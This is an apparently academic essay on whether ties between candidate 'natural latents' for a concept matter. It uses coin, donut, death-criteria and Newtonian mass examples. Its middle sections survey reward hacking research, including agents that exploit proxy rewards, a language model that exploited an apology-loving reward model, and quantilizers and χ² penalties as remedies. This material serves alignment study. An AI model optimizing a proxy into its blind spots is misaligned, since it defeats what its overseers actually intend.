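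The number of candidates still makes some difference. With 1,001 natural candidates, the one a system adopts disagrees with any particular rival in at most a fraction 1.5ε of cases. But it may disagree with different rivals in different cases, so the bound on the share of cases in which it disagrees with at least one of them is 1,000 times as high. For this bound to guarantee that all 1,001 agree in 99% of cases, the errors would have to be below 0.000007 bits.

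### Overlap in parts and overlap in function

Lewis admitted that almost-identity does not solve every version of the problem. The house with the garage and the house without it have much in common, but they are not almost identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* adds an example from Quine, a mountain with two peaks that could also count as two mountains. Neither peak is almost identical to the other or to the whole. These cases resemble the coin example with 20% type E, where the candidates overlap substantially but are far from equivalent. The theorem rules out such a tie between two nearly natural latents, so it can rule one out for "house" or "mountain" only if the candidates for those words are natural latents.

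In *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, López de Sa (2014) argues that the almost-one solution is sufficient by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version counts things as one if they are not wholly distinct, which resolves the case of Fred's house. Applied to concepts, this standard would make it far too easy to show that ties are harmless. It would count the definitions of "heads-heavy" that start at 50% and at 70% as one, because both include every coin that lands heads at least 70% of the time.

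Hud Hudson objects that even when we count strictly, there seems to be only one cloud. This is a problem for Lewis's account of counting, but it does not weaken the argument about concepts, which assumes that there are two candidates.

C. S. Sutton's objection in *Almost One, Overlap and Function* (2015) applies more directly. Sutton argues that sharing most of their parts does not make two things count as one, and that overlap in function is a better test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, we naturally count two objects with very different functions as two, even if they share a lot of material. Three routes to work can likewise count as three although they differ only in one short stretch.

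Agreement on most cases corresponds to shared parts, so Sutton's argument suggests asking whether tied candidates also do the same job. The theorem's conditions ensure that any two natural latents over the same observables do one job almost equally well, which is to carry the information that one observable provides about another. When E coins are one in 1,000, the two batches share 1.0104 bits, and C1 and C2 each account for all but 0.0104 of them. If the person uses the labels only to predict how a coin will land, the candidates pass both Lewis's test and Sutton's.

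People also use concepts to decide what to buy, keep or destroy, and neither condition on a natural latent covers these uses. If the person tells the system to melt down every A coin, then under C1 it destroys every fair coin the mint has made, and under C2 it destroys none.

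## The case that rare disagreements still matter

The order to melt every A coin shows that a low rate of disagreement does not determine how much harm the disagreements do. One can accept the uniqueness theorem and still think rare cases matter. The stakes in them may be high, they may become common, a system may search for them, and a single decision may depend on many concepts at once. Most of this reasoning comes from statistics and research on reward functions, and applying it to natural latents is a reconstruction.

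### Stakes

The expected loss from adopting the wrong candidate is a product:

expected loss = P(contested case) × average loss per contested case

The theorem limits the probability of a disagreement but not the loss it causes. Suppose one coin in a thousand is fair, and a system mistakenly melts every fair coin. If a fair coin is worth $1, like an ordinary coin, the system loses a tenth of a cent on average for each coin it sorts. If collectors would pay $1 million for a fair coin, it loses $1,000 on average. The mediation and redundancy errors are the same in both cases.

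Someone who can put a ceiling on the loss can still use the theorem. If both candidates have errors of at most ε bits, the expected loss is at most 1.5ε times the ceiling. But with a ceiling of $1 million and a tolerance of $1 per coin, ε must be below 0.0000007 bits, and the candidates in the coin example have mediation errors about 15,000 times as large.

A defender of ties could also say that people would already have drawn the distinction if it mattered to them. This is plausible for Fred's house, since people who buy and sell houses regularly come across garages. It is much less plausible for the coins, since someone who has never seen a fair coin has never had to decide what one is worth.

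### When circumstances change

The rate of disagreement is an average over the distribution that the models learned, and that distribution may change. Let W be the largest factor by which any kind of case becomes more likely. Adding up the contested cases gives

new rate of disagreement ≤ W × old rate of disagreement

W has to cover every kind of case, because nobody knows in advance which ones are contested.

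Suppose the mint changes its process so that half of its new coins are fair. E coins become 500 times as common, while A and B coins each become about half as common, so W is 500. The limit on disagreement is then 500 × 0.1%, or 50%. If we keep translating between C1 and C2 as before, they do disagree on half the coins. The theorem does not rule this out, because its upper bound on the old rate was 0.52%, and 500 times that is 260%. To guarantee at most 1% disagreement after such a change, the errors must be below 0.000013 bits.

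Machine learning has a closely related problem, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well in tests but behave differently in use.

W is often small. A bank that sorts coins made the same way at the same mint can expect a W close to 1, and even at W = 2 the candidates would agree on 99.8% of coins. But this reply depends on an accurate forecast of W. If the old distribution gives some kind of case zero probability, no finite W covers it.

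### Two criteria of death

For most of history, people could judge death by the heart and lungs or by the brain and get the same answer. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, explains that this is because the brain dies without blood, and the heart and lungs stop without signals from the brain. If we treat the states of the heart and brain as two observables, whether someone was dead was very nearly redundant, because people could soon tell from either one.

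Two machines broke this link. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* describes how mechanical ventilators kept brain failure from leading to cardiac arrest. Heart-lung bypass, which keeps blood circulating during heart surgery, kept cardiac arrest from leading to brain failure. According to *Brain death*, Mollaret and Goulon in 1959 described a comatose patient who could not breathe unaided and had no brainstem reflexes or measurable electrical activity in the brain, a condition they called *coma dépassé* (a state beyond coma). Such a patient on a ventilator meets the neurological criterion for death but not the circulatory one.

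In May 1968 surgeons at the Medical College of Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, about 20 hours after he arrived with a brain hemorrhage from a fall. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. In 1972 the court found for the doctors, ruling that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. Clinton notes that no American court had accepted a neurological definition of death before. Whether the surgeons had killed a patient depended on which of two criteria for death the court applied, and those criteria had hardly ever given different answers.

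Such cases are no longer negligible. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on brain death detection in German hospitals* examined 11,100 patients who died with brain injuries in three German states. Doctors had confirmed brain death in 7.1% of those who died before the pandemic and 6.5% of those who died during it. The share among all deaths must be much smaller, but doctors in intensive care see the contested case routinely. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Patients* cites a meta-analysis in which 12.6% of patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest were brain-dead. The rate was more than three times as high after resuscitation with a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body as after conventional resuscitation, probably because those patients' hearts had stopped for longer, so the newer technique restores circulation in people whose brains have already failed. Nobody could have estimated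 W for this change from death records from 1900.

American lawmakers then had an argument much like the one about ties. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, now law in 37 states, counts someone as dead if either criterion applies and doesn't explain how the two are related. A presidential commission defended this, granting that there were gaps but judging them narrow enough to accept for the sake of a law that every state could adopt. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death "must be adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number". They proposed a statute under which all death is brain death and a stopped heart is normally sufficient evidence of it.

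Clinton thinks later technology has shown that Bernat was right. An attempt to revise the act began in 2020 and stopped without agreement in 2023. Still, the act worked for more than 30 years, which gives the commission's view some support. The revision also ran into disputes that have little to do with the tie, such as whether doctors can test every function of the brain.

### Selecting for contested cases

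Contested cases may also be exactly the ones someone is looking for. A transplant surgeon needs a donor who is legally dead and whose organs still have a blood supply. Before ventilators, practically no one fitted this description. *Death pluralism* notes that the neurological criterion let doctors declare death before the heart stopped, which made it possible to transplant vital organs. So a search for the best donors mostly finds people on whom the two criteria disagree, however rare such people are among the dead.

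We can measure how strong a search has to be by the KL divergence between the cases it selects and the ordinary ones. Suppose contested cases have probability p at first and probability s after the selection. The smallest divergence that can produce this change is

D = s log₂(s / p) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s) / (1 − p)]

A selection reaches this minimum if it doesn't change the relative frequencies within each group. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses an equivalent formula for how much a language model's output distribution must change to make one rare output common. The formula gives the following figures for contested cases that start at 0.1%.

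| Share of selected cases that are contested | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 3.98 bits |
| 100% | 9.97 bits |

About 4 bits of information, the amount needed to pick one option out of 16, is enough to make contested cases half of the total.

An ordinary search can be this strong. Suppose a gambler tells the system to find the A coin in a pile that lands heads most often. C1 counts fair coins as A, and they land heads more often than true A coins, so the system will choose a fair coin whenever the pile contains one. A pile of 693 coins has a 50% chance of containing a fair coin, and a pile of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. If the gambler would have settled on C2 after learning about fair coins, the system searching the larger pile will almost always choose a coin that the gambler would call a B.

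For the smaller pile, the choice shifts the distribution of coins by about 4.5 bits, half a bit above the minimum, because the system also skips every B coin. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a ceiling on how far picking the best of n options can shift a distribution, which is 8 bits for 693 options.

Selection raises the share of contested cases only when they score better than others. If the gambler had asked for the shiniest A coin, and fair coins were no shinier than the rest, about 0.2% of the chosen coins would be fair, which is their usual share of C1's category A. A defender of ties could hope that most searches are like this, but that hope is weakest when the system searches for extremes, because contested cases have unusual combinations of features, and such combinations often get the highest scores.

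### Evidence from reward functions

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the same effect in more detail. An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and learns to maximize a reward. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy that seems to match it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward over the situations that some base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy gets. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded self-driving cars for raising the average speed. With human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway and left other cars waiting indefinitely.

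C1 is a very good proxy for C2 by this standard. If the system gets one point for each A coin it hands over, its scores under C1 and C2 have a correlation of 0.998 over coins drawn at random. But when the system chooses from piles of 5,000 to please the gambler, its score under C1 rises from 50% to 100%, and its score under C2 falls from 50% to 0.7%.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can go. If r is the correlation and the optimized policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

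true improvement ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the base policy. The quantity χ², which also measures how far one distribution is from another, is the average factor by which the agent's choices have become more common, minus one. It is therefore at most W − 1. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent has certainly improved on the base policy.

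For the pile of 693 coins, χ² is about 250. The score under C1 improves by 0.999 standard deviations, and the penalty for shifting the distribution is 0.998, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of 0.001 standard deviations under C2. The actual improvement is the same. With a slightly larger pile, the system would do worse than if it had picked coins at random.

A closely related theorem concerns proxies learned from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a reward model with low average error on its training distribution can still lead to high regret, which is the true reward an agent loses by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. If some bad policy leads only to situations that are rare in the data, a reward model can be wrong about all of them, and so rank that policy highest, while its average error stays small.

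A low average error does ensure safety when the data cover every situation and the error is small enough relative to the probability of the rarest one. If every situation has probability at least p, an average error of ε means that the error in any one situation is at most ε/p. C1, used as a model of C2, has an average error of 0.001, and the rarest type of coin also has a probability of 0.001, so this bound allows C1 to be completely wrong about that type. Fluri and colleagues also find that the mismatch can persist when training penalizes the agent for moving away from a reference policy.

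In experiments, optimization has found such gaps. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, and in every one the agent that optimized the proxy without restraint did worse than the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the true score fell from about −73,000 to −599,000. A case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model being trained exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

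*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a reward model has to be reliable where optimization will lead, as well as on the existing data. A two-point example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that optimizing a reward that looks predictive in training can lower the rate at which people find the outputs acceptable.

None of these experiments involved natural latents. A reward model may also be mistaken, whereas tied candidates fit past use equally well. These differences matter little to the selection argument, which requires only that the proxy and the intended concept diverge in some rare kind of case.

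### Optimizing less

If selection makes contested cases common, a system could select less strongly. The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, from a paper by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Taylor was concerned about agents that maximize a goal that omits something their operators care about, such as an agent that makes money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions by how well they achieve its goal, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

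This limits W. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If contested cases made up 0.1% of that distribution, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will choose one at most 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, when a determined search might have found the rotten one.

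A limit on KL divergence is much looser. Picking from the top 10% shifts the distribution by at most 3.3 bits, but other policies within 3.3 bits of the trusted distribution could make contested cases 43% of the total. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a case becomes more common, so making one rare kind of case much more common adds little to the divergence. This is partly why Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² instead. In the insulin simulation, their χ² penalty raised the true score to about −48,000, well above the base policy's.

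Kwa and colleagues found a case in which a KL limit gives no protection. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward by occasionally producing extreme outputs, while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and achieving no more true value than it does. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, however, loosening the KL penalty enough makes the true value arbitrarily high. Two yes-or-no candidates can disagree only by a bounded amount on each case, so heavy tails are not a concern for a score that counts A coins. They become a concern when the stakes in contested cases are unbounded. Independence is also doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it.

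Their measurements give some support to the view that ties are harmless. Rewards from the two open-source reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one model would overrate, and the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 19 bits of divergence for a negligible gain. Some flaws are therefore too improbable to be worth reaching, but a contested case that comes up once in 1,000 times is much more likely than that string.

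Mild optimization has drawbacks. If only one action in 10,000 does what the person needs, a quantilizer with q = 10% will choose it at most once in 1,000 attempts on average. The ceiling on W also applies only to a single choice, so over three choices, each with a ceiling of 10, some sequences of actions may become 1,000 times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues observed such a build-up in the insulin simulation, where doses slightly below the usual ones led over time to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where the trusted distribution would come from. For ties, that distribution would have to be one where contested cases are known to be rare, and the person's own experience may be too small a sample to show that.

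In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, rather than relying on the proxy alone. In their five test environments, the resulting policies did better in the worst case than policies trained with the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. But when the reference policy never reaches a situation, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

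### Recomputing the latents

Another reply is that the theorem was never meant to hold across a change of distribution. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent relative to one distribution over the observables. When that distribution changes, one can recalculate the errors and look for new natural latents.

This works well as a warning in the coin example. Once half the coins are fair, each candidate has a mediation error of 0.69 bits. The two batches of flips share only 1.5 bits in total, so neither candidate is still close to natural. A variable with three values, one for each type of coin, has practically no error, and by the theorem any other natural latent must nearly match it.

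Some evidence for the same strategy comes from training language models, whose outputs drift away from those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as this happens, giving more weight to the old examples that the current model is more likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of retraining, using one reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The harm from optimizing a flawed reward shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds.

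Reweighting old examples cannot help if none of them is a contested case. The person who labeled 100 coins probably never saw a fair one, so no reweighting of those labels will show how to classify fair coins. Fresh data would reveal the third type, but the system gets that data only after the change has begun, and perhaps after the system has melted some of the coins. Even then, the new latent shows only that there are three types, not whether the person's order to melt the A coins covered the fair ones.

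### Many concepts at once

The figures so far concern one concept, and a single decision may depend on hundreds. Suppose a contract uses 200 terms, each contested in 0.1% of the situations that arise under it. The chance that at least one term is contested in a given situation may be as high as

200 × 0.1% = 20%

If the terms become contested independently, the chance that at least one is contested in a given situation is 18%. If they all become contested in the same situations, the chance is only 0.1%, but all 200 are then contested at once. The average number of contested terms per situation is 0.2 in both cases, so if the losses add up, the expected loss is also the same.

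The theorem's upper bounds are higher than the true disagreement rates, so they add up faster. With a bound of 0.52% per term, the total for 200 terms is 104%, which doesn't rule out any rate of disagreement.

A contested term need not change the decision. Two readings of "delivery" may both imply that the buyer has to pay. If only one contested term in 20 makes a difference, the 20% falls to 1%. People also write contracts, laws and safety rules with some slack, so that the result doesn't depend on any single word. How far this helps depends on how the system makes decisions. If it compares many plans and keeps the one that scores highest, it will favor plans where the reading of a term makes a difference and its own reading is the more permissive one.

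The theorem alone keeps the chance of any contested term below 1% only if every latent has errors below 0.000033 bits. If selection or a change in circumstances can make contested cases ten times as common, the limit falls to 0.0000033 bits.

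## The case that the theorem misses the ties that matter

The calculations so far assume that both candidates meet the theorem's premises. A critic can argue that in the ties that cause trouble, they seldom do. For example, the two candidates may be natural over different observables. Scientists may find new observables that the old concept never had to cover. A word may name some of a latent's values rather than the latent itself. In each situation, the candidates can tie and still disagree about a large share of cases.

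### Three boxes of donuts

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work described to them an office that gets three boxes of donuts a day, where someone takes one donut from each box. All three boxes have the same mix of sizes, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same mix of flavors. The reader asked whether the flavor link between boxes 1 and 2 rules out a natural latent, even though all three boxes share a mix of sizes.

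A simplified version can be solved exactly. Each morning the bakery tosses three coins. One decides whether all the donuts that day are big or small, another sets the flavor in boxes 1 and 2, and the last sets the flavor in box 3. A single donut then reveals the size and flavor of every donut in its box. Size is an exact natural latent over boxes 1 and 3, and the exact natural latent over boxes 1 and 2 is size together with their shared flavor, but there is no natural latent over all three boxes. Size alone has a mediation error of one bit, because someone who knows the size can still learn the flavor in box 2 from box 1. Size together with the flavor of boxes 1 and 2 has a redundancy error of one bit, because a donut from box 3 doesn't reveal that flavor.

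The two natural latents differ by a full bit even though neither has any error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they are natural over different pairs of boxes. They could differ even more. If boxes 1 and 3 matched only in size, and boxes 1 and 2 only in flavor, one natural latent would be the size and the other the flavor, and knowing one wouldn't help in guessing the other.

The two criteria of death have a similar structure. The pulses at the wrist and neck each show whether blood is circulating, and circulation is roughly a natural latent over them. The pupil and cough reflexes each show whether the brainstem works, and brainstem function is roughly a natural latent over those. The theorem does not compare the two latents, because they have no observables in common. Before ventilators, a single latent would have been close to natural over all four signs.

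What a latent can include also depends on how we divide the observables. For the concept "human", if each observable is one person, redundancy requires that any one person reveal the latent, so it can include only what everyone shares, such as basic anatomy. If each observable is a large random group, the latent can also include averages, such as the typical difference in height between men and women. A reader who raised this point suggested that there might be a "universal" concept and a "statistical" one. Wentworth agreed that using single people would limit the latent to something like universal generalizations, but said that his weaker condition, which uses large samples, allows for averages.

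Another reader worried about subgroups. Children resemble each other more than they resemble people in general, and so do members of one ethnic group. A latent that made all individuals independent would have to include what is distinctive about every such subgroup, which would make it far more complicated than what anyone means by "human".

### Locality and scale

One reply to the donut problem is to treat size and flavor as separate variables. There is then a natural latent over the three sizes and another over the flavors in boxes 1 and 2. The reader who proposed this warned that someone who can split variables freely can find a natural latent for almost any collection, even one of car tires, trees and philosophy papers. He suggested checking how much of the original information the split leaves out, since a latent that covers only a small part of each object is not a useful abstraction.

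Wentworth replied that the world already supplies a division. He assumes that each observable is a small region of space and time. Any agent is partly bound to this division, because its sensors and limbs are in particular places. Agents can still choose larger or smaller regions, but he expects locality to "mostly" settle the starting point they need.

This is plausible for the gas, where two agents who chose different chunks would still find the same temperature. It helps less with the donuts, because size and flavor are properties of one object in one place. It also doesn't determine which regions a concept covers. The heart and the brain are both compact regions of the body, so locality gives no reason to define death by the failure of one rather than the other.

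Another critic objected that a realistic agent would end up with an endless hierarchy of latents, most of which don't matter. Wentworth answered that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. What all cats have in common is spread across the planet, while the details of one cat's genome are spread only across that cat's cells. He would therefore start by assuming that latents covering more of space and time are more likely to be relevant, then adjust for what a particular agent is likely to encounter.

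The critic replied that the traits cats share across the world may not be the ones that matter most. A mouse needs to avoid the cat every time, not only after it has seen several. Wentworth's rule could still break some ties. In the original donut example, it would select size, which all three boxes share, over flavor. But it cannot break the tie between circulation and brain function, since every living person has both. A latent may also be relevant to more agents without being what a speaker meant.

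### Latents that survive a change of mixture

Wentworth and Lorell have another theorem that might help, about latents that are natural in several kinds of circumstances at once. They wanted to know what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. Redness seems to be a natural latent over the parts of each object, but the two objects have different distributions.

Take distributions P1 to Pk over the same observables, one for each kind of object or circumstance. Mix them with weights α1 to αk, which are never negative and add up to 1:

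P(X) = α1 P1(X) + … + αk Pk(X)

Since a latent is defined by its probability distribution given the observables, we can test the same latent on the mixture and on each component. Under the theorem, a latent that is approximately natural over the mixture, and remains so when the weights change, is also approximately natural over every component. If the error on the mixture is ε, the error on component j is at most ε/αj, where αj is that component's weight.

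One reader illustrated the idea with a collection of pictures of red objects, 99% of them cars and 1% apples. A latent that is approximately natural over this collection will mostly be about cars. If it must also stay natural as the proportions change, it can't include anything specific to cars or to apples, which leaves redness.

For redundancy, the proof doesn't need the weights to change. Someone who knows which component a case comes from can predict the latent from one observable at least as well as someone who doesn't. The error on the mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the errors on the components. Because no error is negative, αj times the error on component j is at most ε.

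Mediation is harder, because mixing can hide a dependence. Suppose two boxes hold donuts of the same flavor on half of all days and opposite flavors on the other half, with vanilla and chocolate equally common in each box. Over all days, the first donut's flavor doesn't help predict the second's, so a constant is an exact natural latent. But on the same-flavor days alone, the two flavors share one bit of information, so a constant doesn't mediate between them.

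Wentworth and Lorell use two versions of robustness to rule out such cases. In the simple version, the error must stay below ε for every choice of weights. These choices include putting all the weight on a single component, so the conclusion follows immediately. The other version requires the error's rate of change with respect to the weights to be zero, and their proof uses this at only one set of weights.

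The donut example shows that this condition is not enough. When the two kinds of day are equally common, the constant's mediation error is zero. Since the error cannot be negative, its rate of change there is also zero, and the condition holds. The theorem then implies that the error on same-flavor days is zero, but it is one bit. The proof goes wrong near the end, where it replaces an average over a single component with averages over all of them. The result does hold if the error stays constant over a range of weights, at least when the variables have finitely many values.

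The simple version could work as a test for ties. In the coin example, suppose one distribution contains equal numbers of A and B coins and another contains only fair coins. C1 is natural over each alone, but its mediation error grows as we mix in more fair coins, so it is not robust. A variable with a separate value for each of the three coin types has practically no error however we weight the two distributions.

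A system can run this test only if its model already includes the new circumstances. The distributions must also be over the same observables, so the theorem cannot be used to compare circulation with brain function. If the system checks only one mixture, the bound is weak for rare components. With an error of 0.01 bits on the mixture, a component that makes up a thousandth of it could have an error of 10 bits.

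### Newtonian mass

New instruments can reveal differences that nobody could have observed when a concept formed. In relativity, the relativistic mass of an object moving at speed v is its proper mass multiplied by

γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 3,000 kilometers a second, or 1% of the speed of light, γ is 1.00005. At 90% of the speed of light it is 1/√0.19, which is the factor of 2.3 in the opening example.

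In Newton's mechanics, an object's mass is its momentum divided by its velocity, and it is also the same at every speed. Relativity splits these properties between two quantities, since relativistic mass is momentum divided by velocity, while proper mass is the same at every speed. Whichever one we take the Newtonians' word "mass" to have referred to, one of their central beliefs about mass comes out true and another false. Field argues in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* that the word partially referred to both, so we don't have to choose.

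Field analyzes an older case in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Physicists before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight. People said "heavier than" almost only of things at the Earth's surface, where the two go together, and their usage favored neither reading overall. No third relation fits better. If the phrase stood for nothing, then nobody before Newton said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which Field finds hard to accept. He concludes that the phrase "sort of stood for" both relations. A 30-kilogram rock on the Moon is more massive than a 10-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs about half as much. On Field's view, there is no fact about which of them is heavier in the old sense.

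Relativistic mass and proper mass can each be a natural latent, but over different observables. Suppose two instruments each measure a passing particle's momentum divided by its velocity. The natural latent over their readings is the relativistic mass. Now suppose the particle passes twice at unrelated speeds, and each observable is its energy and momentum on one pass. The two passes share only the proper mass, so that is the natural latent.

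The theorem holds for Newton's observations, where the two masses nearly determine each other. It doesn't extend to fast particles. Newton's observations included none, so no rate of disagreement measured on them would have revealed this limit.

Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, argues that there was never a tie. In relativity, an object's energy E and momentum p combine to give its mass:

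m = √(E²/c² − p²) / c

Observers moving at different speeds measure different energies and momenta but calculate the same m. He says that momentum and energy grow with speed but mass does not, and that physicists should drop the idea of relativistic mass. The word "mass" would then refer to the same quantity in both theories. Rivadulla quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein said that no clear definition could be given for a mass that depends on speed. He also cites John Earman, who replied to Field in 1977 that there was strong evidence that the Newtonians' "mass" denoted proper mass.

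If Rivadulla is right, one candidate is more natural and the tie disappears. The particle example gives him some support, since proper mass is the quantity that stays the same from one occasion to the next. But he relies mainly on how physicists understood mass after Einstein, which the Newtonians could not have known. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, discusses a similar difficulty for Philip Kitcher's theory of reference. The beliefs that fix what a word refers to are selected by later writers rather than by the people who used it. Kuhn and Feyerabend thought that neither relativistic quantity was what Newton meant.

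Rivadulla's solution doesn't carry over to "heavier than". Physicists may be able to do without relativistic mass, but they need both mass and weight. Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions we have missed, in which case some of our terms are already indeterminate in ways we can't yet detect.

### Variables and predicates

A natural latent is a variable, but many human concepts are predicates, which apply to some things and not to others. To get a predicate from a variable, someone has to say which of its values the predicate covers.

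In the coin example, the variable with three values is more natural than either C1 or C2, but it leaves open whether the word "A" covers type E. In general, if the finer variable has k values that never came up in past use, a yes-or-no word has 2^k possible extensions, which is 1,024 for ten new types of coin.

Naturalness often doesn't determine which of these predicates to use, even when the choice seems obvious. Suppose the rare coin lands heads 20% of the time instead of 50%. Most people would group it with the A coins, which land heads 10% of the time, rather than with the B coins, which land heads 90% of the time. Both classifications still have a mediation error of about 0.0104 bits, because a batch of 1,000 flips identifies all three types almost perfectly, so the error depends only on how common the types are. People would break this tie by how similar the values are, but the conditions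 on a natural latent don't take that similarity into account.

Relabeling is a simpler source of ties. Field borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a separate community of English speakers develops the theory of complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\". We call them i and −i. Swapping i and −i throughout a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true, so no fact determines which of our symbols translates "/", and the tie is harmless.

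Field points out that the choices are linked. The speakers insist that "/" and "\" are different numbers, so a translator who matches "/" with i has to match "\" with −i. The choices are also linked for the coins, because a system that interprets "A" using C1 and "B" using C2 will classify a fair coin as both "A" and "B". To avoid this, it has to resolve ties for related words together, even if either choice would work for each word alone.

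A defender of the theorem can answer that C1 and C2 are both poor translations and that the system should use the three-valued variable. The person thought there were two types of coin, but there are three. An accurate translation would match "A" and "B" with two of the types and treat E as something the person had not met. A physicist does the same on learning that "heavier than" covered both mass and weight. The theorem supports this approach because the finer variable is the natural one.

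This would be better than choosing between C1 and C2 at random, but an instruction such as "melt every A coin" would still require a yes or no for each coin. The answer also works best when there are only a few values. If every coin had its own bias, the person's two labels would correspond to ranges with no clear edge, as "hot" does.

Field treats ordinary vagueness as indeterminacy of this sort. Someone may know all about Joe's income, assets and debts, and about the economy he lives in, and still be unable to say whether he is rich. Timothy Williamson and other philosophers hold that there is a fact about whether Joe is rich, but that nobody can know it. Field finds this "beyond belief" and says that there is no such fact. On either view, a perfect model of Joe's finances would not settle whether he is rich.

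### Whether human concepts are natural latents

A more basic objection is that many human concepts may not be natural latents. Harwood argues this in *Abstractions are not Natural*, which is about Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same abstractions. Harwood thinks that when minds do converge, they do so almost entirely because they are alike.

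He says they have to be alike in four ways. They need similar senses, since a system with a black-and-white camera will not learn "blue". They need similar surroundings, since someone who has never come across a laptop will have no concept of one. They need similar constraints, since a system with plenty of memory can list what to do in every situation and never form a general category. Finally, they need similar goals.

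Harwood illustrates the last two with a game on a board of six by six pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. At the end, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A player that has to keep its program short will learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If it scores instead for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square, it will learn "rim" and "inner square". These two divisions of the board are unrelated, since the inner square takes up 8 of the 18 pixels in each half.

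The uniqueness theorem is consistent with this example. Each round begins with a random pattern. If the pixels are independent, they share no information, and the natural latent over the board is a constant. Both sets of categories come from the scoring rules. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* replied that the players are part of the world too. Once one player starts to play, its categories become part of the pattern on the board, and another player on the same board would have to learn them to predict the first player's moves.

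Wentworth conceded in his reply that minds must live in mostly the same environment to converge. He did not think they need the same senses, although convergence takes more ability when their senses differ. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful abstractions as human abilities grew. He also accepted that it would count against his hypothesis if minds with different goals and constraints failed to converge, as long as they were capable and had reason to develop general skills. A narrow system such as the pixel player may use only some of the natural abstractions.

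He accepts that a system could think in other ways. It could simulate the world in full detail, which would give correct answers but take an enormous amount of computation, or it could save computation by using abstractions that don't fit the world, and get wrong answers. He expects reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient to go through natural abstractions. He also says that any environment has a discrete set of them, rather than a continuous range.

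This would limit the number of possible ties but could make the remaining ones worse. Two natural latents over the same observables are nearly identical, so two members of the set that clearly differ must be natural over different observables. The theorem doesn't cover how often such latents disagree. Even if Wentworth is right about convergence, a system and a person could share the whole set and still have to work out which member a word refers to.

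Another comment under *Abstractions are not Natural* returns to the problem of predicates. The writer points out that distance is a natural abstraction but the meter is not, since other cultures used yards, cubits and stadia. Honeybees do one dance for food close to the hive and a different one for food more than about 40 meters away. People can measure the same distances, but the point at which the dance changes may be specific to bees.

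Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, takes a position between Harwood's and Wentworth's in remarks quoted in the same discussion. He would not be surprised if an AI system's thoughts about electrons matched ours. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the system's own workings, and doubts that it would have a concept like "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment.

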